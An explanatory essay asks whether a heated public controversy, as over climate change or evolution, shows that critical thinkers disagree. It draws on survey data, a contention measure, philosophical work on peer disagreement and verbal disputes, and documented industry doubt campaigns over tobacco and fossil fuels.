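# Does Public Controversy Show That Critical Thinkers Disagree?

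## What people infer from a controversy

A controversy is a prolonged public dispute in which people take opposing positions with strong feeling. Examples include the disputes over the causes of climate change, the theory of evolution, the safety of vaccines, the origin of COVID-19 and the effects of tax cuts. People often infer from the passion on both sides that thoughtful people must disagree about the matter. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the grounds for belief, have written a good deal about how disagreement should affect a person's confidence, and pollsters and computer scientists have measured how divided various groups are. Their work provides most of what one needs to test this inference, and human-caused climate change is the case with the most material.

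### A quarrel over a word

Two commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning well, argued about the inference under a post called "100 Tips for a Better Life". The post's 59th tip says that people who make you anxious and then promise a solution are grifters. One of the commenters, hermanc1, objected that some problems are real, and offered climate scientists and public health officials during COVID as easy examples of people who cause worry honestly. The other disagreed that the examples were easy. In reply, hermanc1 said that climate change is not controversial "in any meaningful, scientific way". The other commenter took no side on the climate itself but pointed out that many people who are "not obviously irrational" doubt the scientists, which makes the matter controversial in the ordinary sense of the word.

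Both can be right because they have different groups of people in mind. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) makes this precise by measuring contention within a specified population, based on the chance that two people drawn at random from it hold conflicting positions. People with no view don't conflict with anyone. If a share *p* of the population holds one position and a share *q* holds the other, the chance of drawing a conflicting pair is 2*pq*, because either position can be drawn first. This chance is at most one half, so dividing it by one half gives contention, 4*pq*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

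Evolution shows how far the answer can move with the population. In surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2014, 98% of the members of a large American scientific society said that living things have evolved, while 31% of American adults said that they have existed in their present form since the beginning. Suppose everyone else in each group took the opposite view. Contention would then be about 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the public. (Both figures are ceilings, since some people gave no answer.)

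Americans also disagree about what causes global warming. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adults, found that 59% think it is mostly human-caused and 27% attribute it mostly to natural changes. Contention is about 0.64 if the rest are counted as having no position, whereas studies cited in the same report put agreement among climate scientists at 90% or higher. Public opinion differs greatly by party. The National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* quotes a March 2026 poll in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, including those who lean toward each party, blamed human activity.

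So hermanc1 was right about the scientists, and the other commenter was right about the public. But contention only measures how many people disagree. It was 0.88 in an online poll about "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that some people saw as black and blue and others as white and gold, and hardly anyone would consider that disagreement comparable to the one over Britain's vote to leave the European Union. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest that a disagreement must also be important, and perhaps held with conviction, to be a controversy.

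### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a claim controversial may mean any of these:

- There is a heated public reaction, with people on both sides.
- Critical thinkers disagree about the claim.
- The evidence leaves the question open.
- One should be less confident about the claim, or put off acting on it.

The list is an argument in which each line is inferred from the one above it. Any of these inferences can fail, but people make them without noticing and often accept the last line after examining only the first.

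Inferring from a heated public reaction that critical thinkers disagree can be a mistake. The philosopher David Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, cites a 2012 Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans said that God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. The dispute over human origins is old, bitter and widespread, even though the palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists who study the question nearly all agree.

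Disagreement among critical thinkers also doesn't show that the evidence leaves a question open. Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill, add a 20% tip and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Over the years they have been right equally often when they checked with a calculator, and tonight neither is tired or has drunk more than usual. Both are capable and have the same evidence, but the total on the bill and the rules of arithmetic still fix one answer. Each has reason to wonder which of them made a mistake, and they can find out with a calculator.

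The last inference is that if a question is open, we should lower our confidence or delay acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should suspend judgment on which treatment is better. She already considers them tied, so she has no confidence to lower. But she can't avoid choosing a treatment, because each day she spends studying the question is a day she has decided against surgery. We can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but we can only act or not act. Likewise, a government that waits for more evidence about the climate has chosen a policy for the meantime.

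A counterexample shows that a public controversy can exist without a real division among people who know the subject, but controversy might still be decent evidence of one. In the survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 25% thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists about whether global warming is happening, while 54% thought most scientists agree that it is. Some of the 25% may have inferred this disagreement from the public controversy, and others may have heard somebody say it.

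### Critical thinkers, experts and peers

The second item in the list depends on who counts as a critical thinker. Here, a critical thinker is someone who knows the main evidence on a question and weighs it by the same standards whichever side it favours. An expert is someone with specialist training and knowledge in the field. A question is open if the available evidence and argument do not decisively favour one answer, however many people dispute it.

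The term "epistemic peer" compares two people. Your peer on a question is about as well informed as you are and about as likely to judge it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that affect that likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions and bias. Peers can differ on individual factors as long as the differences roughly cancel out, and they can both be poor judges of the question.

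Experts usually know the evidence, which is half of what critical thinking requires, but they may still weigh it unevenly. Christensen notes that a liberal might suspect economists who study the minimum wage of favouring conclusions that suit the well off, because economists tend to be well off themselves. A conservative might suspect them of bias because universities lean left and hire people who agree with them. He calls both arguments caricatures, and neither proves that any economist is biased, but they describe ways in which a person could master a literature and still misjudge it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people, even among those who argue fluently, had never put themselves in the position of someone who thinks differently.

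A layperson can meet the standard without a degree in the subject. On a technical question, much of the evidence available to them is about the specialists: what they have concluded, by what methods, and how far separate groups of them agree. Someone can weigh that evidence fairly without being able to run a climate model. Few laypeople will manage this on the harder questions. Christensen thinks the empirical arguments about tax and wages are well beyond most Americans, and the same is surely true of much climate science.

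Deciding who the critical thinkers are by looking at their conclusions begs the question, because it assumes the point in dispute. If denying human-caused warming is enough to show that someone cannot weigh evidence, then "critical thinkers agree about the climate" is true by definition. The same method would make critical thinkers agree on any claim, and deniers could use it to support their own view. In the restaurant case, it would amount to saying "my share is $43, she thinks otherwise, so she is the one who made the mistake."

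What one needs is a dispute-independent reason, a reason for rating someone's reliability that does not rest on one's own reasoning about the disputed claim. Christensen gives a homely example. At a high-school music contest you are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel; the man in the next seat is sure of the opposite; then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You may discount his opinion, because what you know about parents doesn't depend on what you thought of the playing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, lists five places where a novice can look for evidence about a supposed expert:

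- the arguments that the rival experts give
- how many other experts agree
- credentials and other appraisals by people who can judge expertise
- interests and biases
- track record

Sometimes the two sides of a dispute share very little neutral ground. A religious fundamentalist who holds that scripture outranks science does not accept that palaeontologists are experts on human origins, so the palaeontologists' agreement cannot serve as a shared premise. Christensen replies that disagreement with such a person gives him little reason to change his mind unless he has positive reason, independent of the dispute, to think the person reliable on this question. He doesn't have to discredit the person first.

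The LessWrong phrase "not obviously irrational" means only that the doubters show no visible defect. A person can fit that description without having seen the evidence, and by Christensen's standard, fitting it is not enough to give their doubt much weight. This is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that when one can't tell who is better placed to judge, one should respond as one would to a peer. Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to a peer. Conciliationists hold that one should often become substantially less confident, while defenders of the steadfast view hold that one may often remain as confident as before.

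### Why a row might be worth heeding

The best argument for taking public dispute seriously comes from *On Liberty*. Mill starts from the fact that people are fallible, and asks why human opinion is nevertheless as sound as it is. His answer is that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Correction needs someone to bring the contrary facts and arguments forward, however, so an opinion earns trust only by standing open to attack. Even Newton's physics, he says, would deserve less assurance if nobody were allowed to question it. (Physicists did later find where Newton's theory breaks down, which rather helps Mill's case.)

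Mill adds that conflicting doctrines commonly each contain part of the truth. He says that educated opinion in the eighteenth century was closer to the truth than Rousseau was, but that Rousseau held the part it lacked. So when a few people disagree with nearly everyone else, Mill thinks it always probable that they have "something worth hearing", even if the majority is right.

This point can be used to defend inferring from a public controversy that critical thinkers disagree. Members of an official body tend to share their training and colleagues, and they have reputations to protect. A doubt that would embarrass them may get no hearing inside the body and surface instead as public anger. Something like this came up in the LessWrong exchange. After offering public health officials as an easy example of honest friends, hermanc1 admitted to having forgotten "the mask fiasco". Early in 2020,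 health authorities in several Western countries advised the general public against wearing masks, and they later reversed themselves, so people who distrusted the official line had a point. hermanc1 had worn a mask on a flight that February.

That is a real consideration, but it isn't enough to support the inference. One case picked out in hindsight cannot show how often a controversy involves a sound objection. And Mill claims that dissenters deserve a hearing, which could be true even if they were wrong and no critical thinker agreed with them. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved. He also conceded that free discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, and he thought a clash of opinions benefited "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" rather than the partisans, whose heat is what people notice in a controversy.

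Scientists are sometimes divided over the same topics as the public. In the Pew data that Dori-Hacohen and colleagues analysed, scientists were about as divided as the public over fracking, offshore drilling and biofuel. The public was also split on evolution and climate change, but scientists largely agreed. Nobody could tell from the public controversy alone whether scientists were divided too. The fracking question also asked whether people favoured or opposed more of it, which mixes beliefs about what fracking does with views about what is worth risking.

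A careful reader therefore first identifies the exact claim and who disputes it. The reader then asks how much the intensity of the dispute shows, what well-informed people think, and whether those on each side have reasoned well. Counting opinions, or asking whether a dissenting minority might be right, is not much use until these questions are answered. How confident to be depends on all of these considerations, and a teacher or editor must also decide whether to present the question as open.

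## Identifying the disputed claim and who disputes it

The first step is to write down one claim, as a sentence that a person could accept or reject, and to name one group of people. "Evolution" and "climate change" are topics, not claims. The wording of the claim also matters. In Pew's 2014 survey, 65% of American adults said that humans and other living things have evolved over time. On a follow-up question about how this happened, 35% of adults chose natural processes such as natural selection, while 24% said that a supreme being guided evolution, according to *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE). So most Americans accept "humans evolved", but only about a third accept "humans evolved through natural processes". Among the scientists surveyed, 98% accepted the first claim and 90% accepted the second.

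### Five claims about the climate

When someone calls climate change controversial, the disputed claim could be any of these:

1. The planet is warming.
2. Humans are the main cause.
3. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by a stated number of degrees.
4. The warming will do a stated amount of harm.
5. Governments should take a stated action, such as taxing carbon.

Someone who thinks the warming is natural has a reason to oppose a carbon tax. But someone who opposes the tax may accept the first four claims and object only that it costs too much or falls hardest on the poor. A vote on a carbon tax therefore reveals little about what voters think is causing the warming.

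The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Temperature records bear directly on the first, and Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported in November 2026 that the year would probably tie with 2024 as the warmest on record. The third claim is about a quantity, for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021. Climate scientists can disagree about which end of that range is right while agreeing completely on the first two claims.

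The fifth claim depends partly on what people care about. The historian Jonathan Zimmerman and the philosopher Emily Robertson treat it very differently from the second. In *The Case for Contention* (2017), they write that whether humans have changed the climate is "simply not subject to reasonable debate", but they want people to debate how to limit the change and who should pay.

Readers can easily mistake news of a dispute over a later claim for news of a dispute over an earlier one. For example, in a U.S. Department of Energy (2025) report released that July, five authors picked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. Those conclusions concern the fourth and fifth claims, and both assume that carbon dioxide warms the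 planet. In a letter of protest, the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), a coalition of state governors, agreed with Wright that "climate change is real and deserves attention" but objected that the report played down the impacts. Someone who heard only that states had attacked the government's climate report might think the two sides disagreed about whether the climate is changing.

However, Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, says the report's authors also tried to overturn well-established science. If so, some of the earlier claims were disputed too, and a reader would have to check the report claim by claim to find out which.

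Something similar happened with Pew's comparison of scientists and the public, which covered 13 questions. In *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), the philosopher of science Daniel Hicks writes that the gaps between the two groups alarmed scientific leaders, who hoped that better communication would increase public "acceptance of scientific facts". But several of the questions asked what people favoured. The vaccine question, according to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015), was whether childhood vaccination should be compulsory. Among the public, 68% said yes and 30% said that parents should decide. A parent who is certain that vaccines are safe could give either answer. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues nevertheless labelled this question "vaccines" and plotted it among topics on which they contrast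 scientific consensus with public dispute.

Some people dispute evolution but not the separate claim that scientists accept it. Of the Americans who told Pew that living things have always existed in their present form, 47% also said that scientists generally agree that humans evolved. Telling this 47% about the consensus would not tell them anything new.

### Disputes about words

Sometimes two people agree on all the facts and disagree only about how to use a word. In the standard example, from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. People agree about how the man and the squirrel moved but disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

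The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for such cases. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls it the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it on which the two people still disagree, and which is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.

Suppose two people disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, banning the word "planet" may leave them with nothing to argue about, since they probably agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

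The test works on the LessWrong quarrel over whether climate change is controversial. Without the word "controversial", hermanc1's point about scientists no longer conflicts with the other commenter's point about the public. The two might still disagree about whether doubters who are "not obviously irrational" give anyone else a reason to doubt. So the quarrel was partly verbal, as Chalmers thinks many philosophical disputes are.

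Agreement can also be merely verbal. Two people may both say "climate change is real" when one means that burning fossil fuels is heating the planet and the other means that the climate has always changed. They would discover that they disagree as soon as they had to put the claim in other words.

Some verbal disputes still matter, because a law or a contract depends on the word. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases "endanger" public health and welfare, and in 2025 it proposed to withdraw that finding, along with the limits on vehicle emissions that rest on it. An argument about what counts as endangering people would be partly about a word, but the answer could affect those limits. Also, a few words are so basic that banning them leaves no way to state a real disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who stopped using it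 would still have moral disagreements but could no longer express them.

### Disputes about values

People can still disagree after the ban on words even if their dispute isn't about the facts. One way to check is to ask each side what finding would change its mind. Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a technique called double crux, in which two people look for a single question whose answer could change either person's mind. Alice opposes gun control but would support it if she learned that it lowered crime. Bob supports it but would oppose it if he learned that it raised crime. They can then focus on how gun control affects crime. But suppose Alice says that an armed population is a free one, and that no crime figures would change her mind. Then she and Bob disagree about how much that kind of freedom is worth.

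A better way to tell whether a dispute is about values is to have both sides assume the same facts and see whether they still disagree about what to do. A refusal to change their minds is not enough to prove it, because people can be stubborn about facts too.

In the vaccination controversy, one has to separate disagreement about who should decide from disagreement about what vaccines do. Hicks draws on the historian Mark Largent, who contrasts two ways of thinking about risk. Health officials count cases across a whole population, so a compulsory programme that prevented 5,000 cases of measles and caused 50 cases of serious side effects would seem well worthwhile to them. Parents think about one child. A parent and an official could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory. The parent may also have a factual question that can't be answered from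 the totals, which is whether this child is unusually likely to suffer a side effect.

Hicks extends the argument to a technical dispute in climate science, where it is less convincing. In the late 1990s Michael Mann and his collaborators estimated past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Their graph looked like a hockey stick, nearly flat for centuries and then rising steeply. Steven McIntyre, who had worked in mining, and the economist Ross McKitrick criticised the statistics in 2003 and 2005. In 2007 the climate scientists Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann replied that the critics guarded so strictly against accepting a wrong estimate that they ignored the risk of rejecting a right one. Hicks thinks each side's standard of proof reflected whether it was more afraid of unnecessary climate policies or unchecked warming.

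McIntyre wrote in 2005 that he was concerned about false positives, meaning wrong estimates that people accept. But the rest of Hicks's account of the critics' motives is largely a guess based on their careers and affiliations. Even if the guess is right, values have no bearing on whether a temperature graph is accurate, though they can properly affect how much evidence a person wants before accepting it.

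Hicks is more convincing in warning that an argument about science can stand in for one about politics. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) similarly says that the moral and social implications of using science are often more contentious than the findings.

### How divided a named group is

Once the claim is fixed, contention measures how divided a particular group is about it. It equals 4*pq* when shares *p* and *q* of the group hold opposing positions. On evolution, the scientists Pew surveyed split 98% to 2%, which gives a contention of about 0.08. The public split 65% to 31%, and 4 × 0.65 × 0.31 is about 0.81. The public's figure would be 0.86 if the 4% who gave neither answer had said that living things have evolved.

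Pew's question on climate change offered three answers: warming is mostly due to human activity, warming is mostly due to natural patterns, or there is no solid evidence of warming. The scientists split 87%, 9% and 3%, and the public split 50%, 23% and 25%. These replies give separate figures for two claims, because anyone who chose either of the first two answers accepts that the planet is warming, and anyone who chose either of the last two denies that humans are the main cause.

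| Claim | Scientists, for and against | Contention | Public, for and against | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things have evolved | 98% and 2% | 0.08 | 65% and 31% | 0.81 |
| The planet is warming | 96% and 3% | 0.12 | 73% and 25% | 0.73 |
| Humans are the main cause | 87% and 12% | 0.42 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 |

The scientists' contention score of 0.42 looks high for a group in which seven out of eight people agree. Contention rises quickly even when the minority is small, and a minority of 5% already gives a score of 0.19. The score is easy to misread as the share of people who dissent.

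The result also depends on the number of positions counted. With three positions, the chance that two randomly chosen people conflict can be as high as two thirds, so Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide that chance by two thirds instead of one half. This gives a contention over Pew's climate question of about 0.32 among the scientists and 0.89 among the public. But they warn that the method treats every pair of different answers as equally opposed. The method would work poorly for the third climate claim, because a scientist who expects 3 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is much closer to one who expects 3.5 °C than to one who expects none.

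Identifying who disputes a claim matters as much as identifying the claim. Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed 2,002 American adults and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a society open to every discipline. Most of the "scientists" in the table therefore don't study the climate. PBS pointed this out when the results appeared, because 87% looked like a drop from the often-quoted figure of 97% agreement among scientists. Contention can also differ greatly between groups. Over Brexit, it was 1.00 among British voters as a whole and 0.16 in Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain.

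Counting people with no position can greatly lower measured contention. Contention between Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's supporters in 2016 was 0.89 among those who voted. Including the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who stayed at home lowers it to 0.31. The drop is so large because two people can conflict only if both voted. The chance of that is 0.589 × 0.589, or about 0.35, and 0.35 × 0.89 is 0.31. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only voters and the second covers the whole electorate, so a dispute can be intense among the people who care about it even when most of the country has no opinion.

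The measure also leaves out a good deal:

- **Conviction.** Someone with a faint leaning counts as much as someone who would never change their mind.
- **Importance.** Users of iSideWith, a website that matches people with political candidates, were deeply divided over incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels, but they rated the issue as unimportant.
- **Influence.** A famous broadcaster and a person who never mentions the subject have equal weight.
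- **Quality of reasoning.** If everyone chose a side by tossing a coin, contention would be close to 1.

Low contention also does not mean that the majority is right. Contention over legalising marijuana was low in the early 1970s, when fewer than 20% of Americans supported legalisation. Contention peaked as support approached half, then began to fall as supporters became the majority.

### Experts, the public, or both

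In *The Case for Contention*, Robertson sorts controversies by whether experts, the public or both are divided. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* explains that she does this using four conditions from a 1937 lecture by the psychologist Edward Thorndike: people disagree; they are fairly competent to judge the question; the dispute is lasting and emotional; and it involves matters of public concern.

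- **Maximally controversial issues** meet all four conditions. Experts and the public are both divided.
- **Expert-public disagreements** lack the second. Experts largely agree, and a significant part of the public disagrees with them.
- **Disagreements solely among experts** meet only the first two. Specialists are divided, but the public is not caught up in the dispute.

The climate claims fall into different categories. Whether humans are the main cause is an expert-public disagreement, and according to David Steiner's review, the book's examples of that kind are global warming and evolution. How much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide brings is disputed mostly among specialists, since few people outside the field have a view on the number. What governments should do divides nearly everyone. So "is climate change controversial?" has no single answer even under Robertson's scheme, because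 each claim has to be classified separately.

Steiner, in *On Teaching Controversy* (2017), asks who decides how much disagreement among experts makes an issue maximally controversial. Robertson (2018), in *Teaching Controversial Issues in American Schools*, says that there must be "reasonable disagreement among fairly knowledgeable people", but someone must still judge what is reasonable and how many people it takes. Contention quantifies the split but doesn't supply a cut-off. Moral questions are harder still, because it is unclear who the experts are.

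The scheme also records who disagrees but not why. *Integrating perspectives on reasoning about controversial issues* (2025), based on a workshop of education researchers, instead sorts controversies by their source. Some come from competing theories or methods, such as the debate over the causes of the First World War. Others come from values, such as the debate over the ethics of nuclear power, or from groups that reject an established finding, such as evolution.

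Pew's question about using animals in research shows why it matters who holds a view. Scientists favoured it by 89% to 9%, while the public split 47% to 50%. As with evolution, scientists mostly agreed and the public was divided. But scientists have studied whether living things evolved, so their agreement is good evidence that evolution happened. They also know more than most people about what animal experiments achieve, but that doesn't make them experts on how much an animal's suffering should count, and some have a stake in the answer because they do the experiments.

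## What a heated public reaction is evidence of

The first inference is from a heated public reaction, or row, to a split among critical thinkers. A row is evidence of a split, though not proof, if rows are more common when critical thinkers are split than when they agree. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a row is if they are split than if they agree. If a row is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1, and hearing about the row shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether critical thinkers are split.

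### The same row over two claims

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that critical thinkers are split over some claim, and then learns of a heated public argument about it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

People will probably fight about a politically charged claim whatever the evidence. Suppose critical thinkers are split over 200 of 1,000 such claims, and the probability of a public controversy is 0.6 when they are split and 0.5 when they agree. Then 120 of the 200 split claims cause controversy, as do 400 of the other 800. Critical thinkers are split over 120 of these 520 controversial claims, so learning that a claim is controversial raises the chance of a split from 20% to only about 23%.

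Few people will ever get angry about a claim that touches nobody's identity or income, such as one about how a species of beetle finds its mates. Suppose the probability of a row over such a claim is 0.2 if critical thinkers are split and 0.02 if they agree. Of the same 1,000 claims, 40 cause a row when there is a split and 16 cause a row when there isn't. A row therefore raises the chance of a split to 40 out of 56, or 71%.

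| | Politically charged claim | Claim about beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a row if critical thinkers are split | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a row if they agree | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| Chance of a split after hearing of a row | 23% | 71% |
| Chance of a split after hearing of no row | 17% | 17% |

Working in odds gives the same answers more quickly. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by each claim's likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.3 for the charged claim and 2.5 for the beetles, which convert to 23% and 71%. A reader who started at 50% would end at 55% and 91%, so the row over the charged claim is weak evidence for that reader too.

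A split among critical thinkers is three times as likely to cause a row over the charged claim as over the beetles. But a row over the beetles is much better evidence of a split, because when critical thinkers agree, people fight about the beetles far less often than about the charged claim. Counting the same row repeatedly is also a mistake. Someone who read ten angry newspaper columns about the charged claim and multiplied the odds of a split by 1.2 for each would arrive at a probability of 61%, even if all ten columnists were reacting to one speech.

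Nobody has measured these probabilities for real controversies. But there is good evidence that several things cause public rows even when critical thinkers agree. The stronger these causes are on a given subject, the closer the ratio is to 1.

### Tobacco

Organised doubt is a deliberate campaign to make a well-supported claim look unsettled. Because the public was growing worried about smoking and health, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 the industry ran a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, telling smokers that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer.

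Scientists inside the companies were coming to a different view. In 1958 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that evidence was growing that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer. A 1962 internal report at R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming and the contrary evidence scant.

The best-known document in the case is a 1969 proposal from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. "Doubt is our product," its writers explained, because they saw it as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* also quotes them calling doubt "the means of establishing a controversy". They hoped a controversy "at the public level" would give them a chance to present what they considered the real facts about smoking.

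The marketing staff may have believed some of this, since an accompanying list of objectives describes the link between smoking and lung cancer as a "false conviction" spread by publicity-seekers. But Brown & Williamson had identified carcinogens in tobacco smoke 17 years earlier, so the company had reason to know better even if its marketing staff did not.

The Tobacco Institute, a trade body, worked on the same principle. It received more than $600 million from tobacco companies between 1958 and 1999. Its staff wanted headlines to call out "Controversy! Contradiction! Other factors! Unknowns!" By the end of 1974 it had printed over a million copies of a pamphlet called "The Cigarette Controversy". In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Institute described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

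A federal court ruled in 2006, after a nine-month trial, that tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. By then some of them had changed their story. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reports that, according to the historian Robert Proctor, cigarette makers were now defending themselves against lawsuits by arguing that everyone had always known smoking was bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

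By 1970, cigarette companies had spent sixteen years and a great deal of money trying to get people to conclude from the row over smoking that doctors were divided. *The science of spin* lists others that have done similar things: asbestos companies, makers of the insecticide DDT, opioid manufacturers and the National Football League, which obscured the link between football and brain disease.

### Fossil fuels

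In December 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. The following April, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) set out a draft campaign against it. Joe Walker worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American trade association, and the 13 listed contributors included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility. Under the plan, the campaign would achieve "victory" when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science and this recognition had become part of the "conventional wisdom".

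The plan had a budget of $2 million up to November 1998, with more to follow for a climate data centre. It called for briefings for science writers in the 20 largest media markets, a steady supply of opinion columns and letters by scientists, and materials for schools. The team might track progress by counting the share of news articles that raised questions about climate change and the number of talk-radio appearances by scientists who doubted the prevailing view. By these measures, the campaign would be succeeding if climate change looked more controversial.

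The team also had a poll suggesting that the approach would work. A research firm had told 1,100 "informed Americans" that some scientists believed there was not enough evidence of a long-term change caused by humans, and 58% then said they were more likely to oppose the treaty.

The document's drafters quoted an environmental campaigner who was pleased that most reporters had stopped presenting global warming as "just a theory over which reasonable scientists could differ", and they wanted to reverse that change. An industry has little need to pay for doubt while experts are honestly divided, and much more once they begin to agree. So a controversy with a campaign behind it might even be a little more probable if critical thinkers agree than if they are split. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1, and the controversy would be slight evidence of agreement.

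A draft plan shows what people intended, but not what they did. To study what ExxonMobil actually said, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 of the company's documents, including internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and the editorial-style advertisements it bought in *The New York Times*. They checked whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. Among documents that took a position, 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

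Doubt is often a reasonable response to evidence, so Supran and Oreskes needed to avoid counting honest caution as deception. In documents from 1990 or earlier, they excused any doubt about whether the planet was warming, and in documents from 1995 or earlier, any doubt about whether humans were responsible. By their account, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first reached the first conclusion in 1990 and the second in 1995. One of them classified all the documents, and when both independently classified a sample of 36, they agreed on the overall position of 89% of the sample.

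ExxonMobil rejects the accusation, saying that it has researched and discussed climate risks openly for decades and that its accusers cherry-picked statements from its files. Cherry-picking is not a strong objection to this study, which included every peer-reviewed paper on the company's own list. A better objection is that Supran and Oreskes treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they were separate until 1999. The advertisements from before the merger were Mobil's, and the internal papers came largely from Exxon. That weakens the charge that one company was contradicting itself, but it doesn't change which advertisements readers of the *Times* saw.

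There is plenty of evidence about the wider industry, though much of it comes from people campaigning against the industry or suing it. In written testimony to a Senate committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, Supran (2024) cites a 1991 strategy by coal and utility companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". He also calculates that ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organisations that denied climate science between 1992 and 2017. In *Climate Fraud 101*, Carpenter and Allen (2026) gathered 101 industry documents for the Center for Climate Integrity, which helps communities seek damages from oil companies. In *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, Kusnetz (2026) reported in October that the Massachusetts attorney general had filed previously undisclosed papers about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations.

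It is harder to say how much of the public's doubt the campaigns caused. Physics Today's *Communicating the science of climate change* noted in 2011 that the case for human-caused warming had become stronger every year while the share of Americans who rejected it had grown. If public disagreement followed the evidence, that share should have shrunk. But climate change had also become a partisan issue over the same period, which could have produced much of the growth even without the oil companies' campaigns.

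### Group identity

People will fight about a claim without being paid to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has pointed out that an ordinary person's belief about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, however they vote or whatever they drive, but it can greatly affect how they get on with friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers. Someone whose friends all hold one view has little to gain from being right and something to lose from disagreeing. People in such a group may take an attack on the belief as an attack on the group and respond with anger.

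Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to blame human activity for global warming, but probably not simply because they have seen more temperature data. Americans' views on warming also tend to correlate with their views on abortion and gun control, even though the three subjects share hardly any evidence. This suggests that many people on both sides, including many who are right, took their position from their group.

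Group identity makes a public row more likely whether or not critical thinkers are split. This moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, so the row is weaker evidence of a split. But the influence of group identity does not show that critical thinkers agree. Democrats and Republicans argue just as bitterly about tax cuts, and economists also disagree on some of the questions in that dispute.

### Online amplification

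Many people now encounter controversies on social media, where a small number of users can make a dispute look much larger than it is. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) report three studies of 1,090 Americans, who thought on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news. Data from the platforms show that between 3% and 7% of users produce most of this material. On a site with 50 million users, 3% is 1.5 million people, enough to fill the comments under articles about vaccines.

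The concentration is just as strong among groups. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) searched 36,000 Reddit communities for cases in which members of one community went into another to attack it. Fewer than 1% of the communities started 74% of these conflicts.

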